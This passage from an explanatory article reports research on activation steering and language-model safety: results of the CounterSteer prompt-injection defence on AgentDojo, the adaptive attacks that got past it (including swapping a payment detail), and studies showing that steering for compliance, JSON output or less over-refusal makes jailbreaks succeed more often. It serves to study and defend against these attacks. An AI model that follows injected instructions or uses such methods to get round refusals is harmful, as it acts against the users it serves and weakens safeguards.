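where d is the direction and s is the strength. With h = (3, 4), d = (0, 1) and s = 4, the subtraction leaves (3, 0), which the formula scales up to (5, 0). The method doesn't need to detect an attack, because the software already knows which text came from a tool. Anything the user wrote remains unedited.

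The table gives results from 180 cases in AgentDojo, a public test of agents. A compromise means that the attacker achieved their goal. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the defended model completed, relative to the original.

| Model | Compromised, no defence | Compromised, CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
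| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% |

On gpt-oss-20b, every attack that succeeded despite steering occurred in a task where the user had told the model to follow instructions in the retrieved content. Steering cannot easily prevent these attacks, because the user may have wanted the model to follow the instruction. Two classifiers that screened tool results for attacks let fewer succeed on this model, but performance on ordinary tasks fell to 47% and 58% of its original level.

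#### An attacker who knows the vector

Russinovich also tested attackers who adapted to the defence. One who knew the exact vector and its strength used an optimised attack, which succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. Without the defence, plain hidden instructions had succeeded in 26 of the same 52. The measured rate of about 4% is uncertain because the sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 13%.

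An automated attacker that kept rewriting its text against the defended agent did better, with a success rate of 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. Without CounterSteer, the rates were 67.3% and 73.0%.

CounterSteer was weakest against attacks that keep the user's task but change a detail, much like altering the account number in a payment. A search over different wordings broke the defence in 13 of 18 such cases, while SecAlign, which finetunes the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), failed in only one. Russinovich found no readable sign that the model would use the false detail until it was writing that detail, after CounterSteer had finished editing. Steering while the model wrote didn't fix the problem either.

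Even the attacker with the exact vector had no control over the server. Anyone who holds the weights can leave inference-time steering out.

### When steering for something else weakens safety

Developers may also steer a model for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two steering vectors for such purposes on three chat models. One, built from harmless instructions paired with refusing and complying replies, made the models more willing to comply. The other made them write in JSON, a structured data format.

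Both vectors had their intended effect but also made the models less safe. On Llama-3-8B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero but raised the attack success rate on direct harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. On Llama-2-7B, the JSON vector raised the share of outputs that were valid JSON from 61% to 74% and the attack success rate from zero to 11.5%.

Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 88.8% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The attacker saw the steered model's answers but did not need to know about the steering or have access to it. The success rates of two other attacks rose by smaller amounts. Those tests used only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, was two more successes.

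A vector about formatting can weaken safety if it happens to point partly away from harmfulness. Suppose a model refuses when the product w·h is above 2, where w is the direction it uses to recognise harm. Adding αv changes the product to

w·h + α(w·v)

If a harmful request starts at 3 and the second term is −1.5, the result is 1.5 and the model no longer refuses. Real refusals are more complicated, but Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens, where a refusal normally begins.

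In preliminary tests, building the compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts reduced the loss of safety while keeping the vector useful.

#### Reducing over-refusal

Steering against over-refusal is even riskier, because its purpose is to make the model answer requests that look harmful. Goyal and Daumé tested five methods on four chat models. One of them, partial orthogonalisation, is meant to avoid this risk. It takes a direction for needless refusals and removes the part it shares with the direction for proper ones. The table shows the method's results. The harm score comes from Llama Guard 2, and lower is safer. The jailbreak column covers 2,500 prompts, made by combining 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests.

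| Model | Harmless requests answered | Harm score, direct requests | Harm score, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 93% | 3% → 6% | 45% → 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 91% | 12% → 7% | 40% → 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 96% | 5% → 4% | 8% → 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 72% | 8% → 4% | 40% → 50% |

Testing only direct requests would have shown almost no loss of safety, and a small improvement on three of the four models, but jailbreaks became more successful on all four. The other methods showed the same pattern, even when their training examples included refusals of harmful requests.

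The likely reason is the overlap in Goyal and Daumé's plot. If a disguised harmful request has nearly the same activation as a harmless one, steering the model towards answering the harmless request will affect both. Adding jailbreaks to the fitting data could help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the result may not carry over to new kinds of jailbreak. The loss of safety also seems to depend on the model, since Nguyen and colleagues reduced over-refusal in one version of Gemma with almost no such loss.
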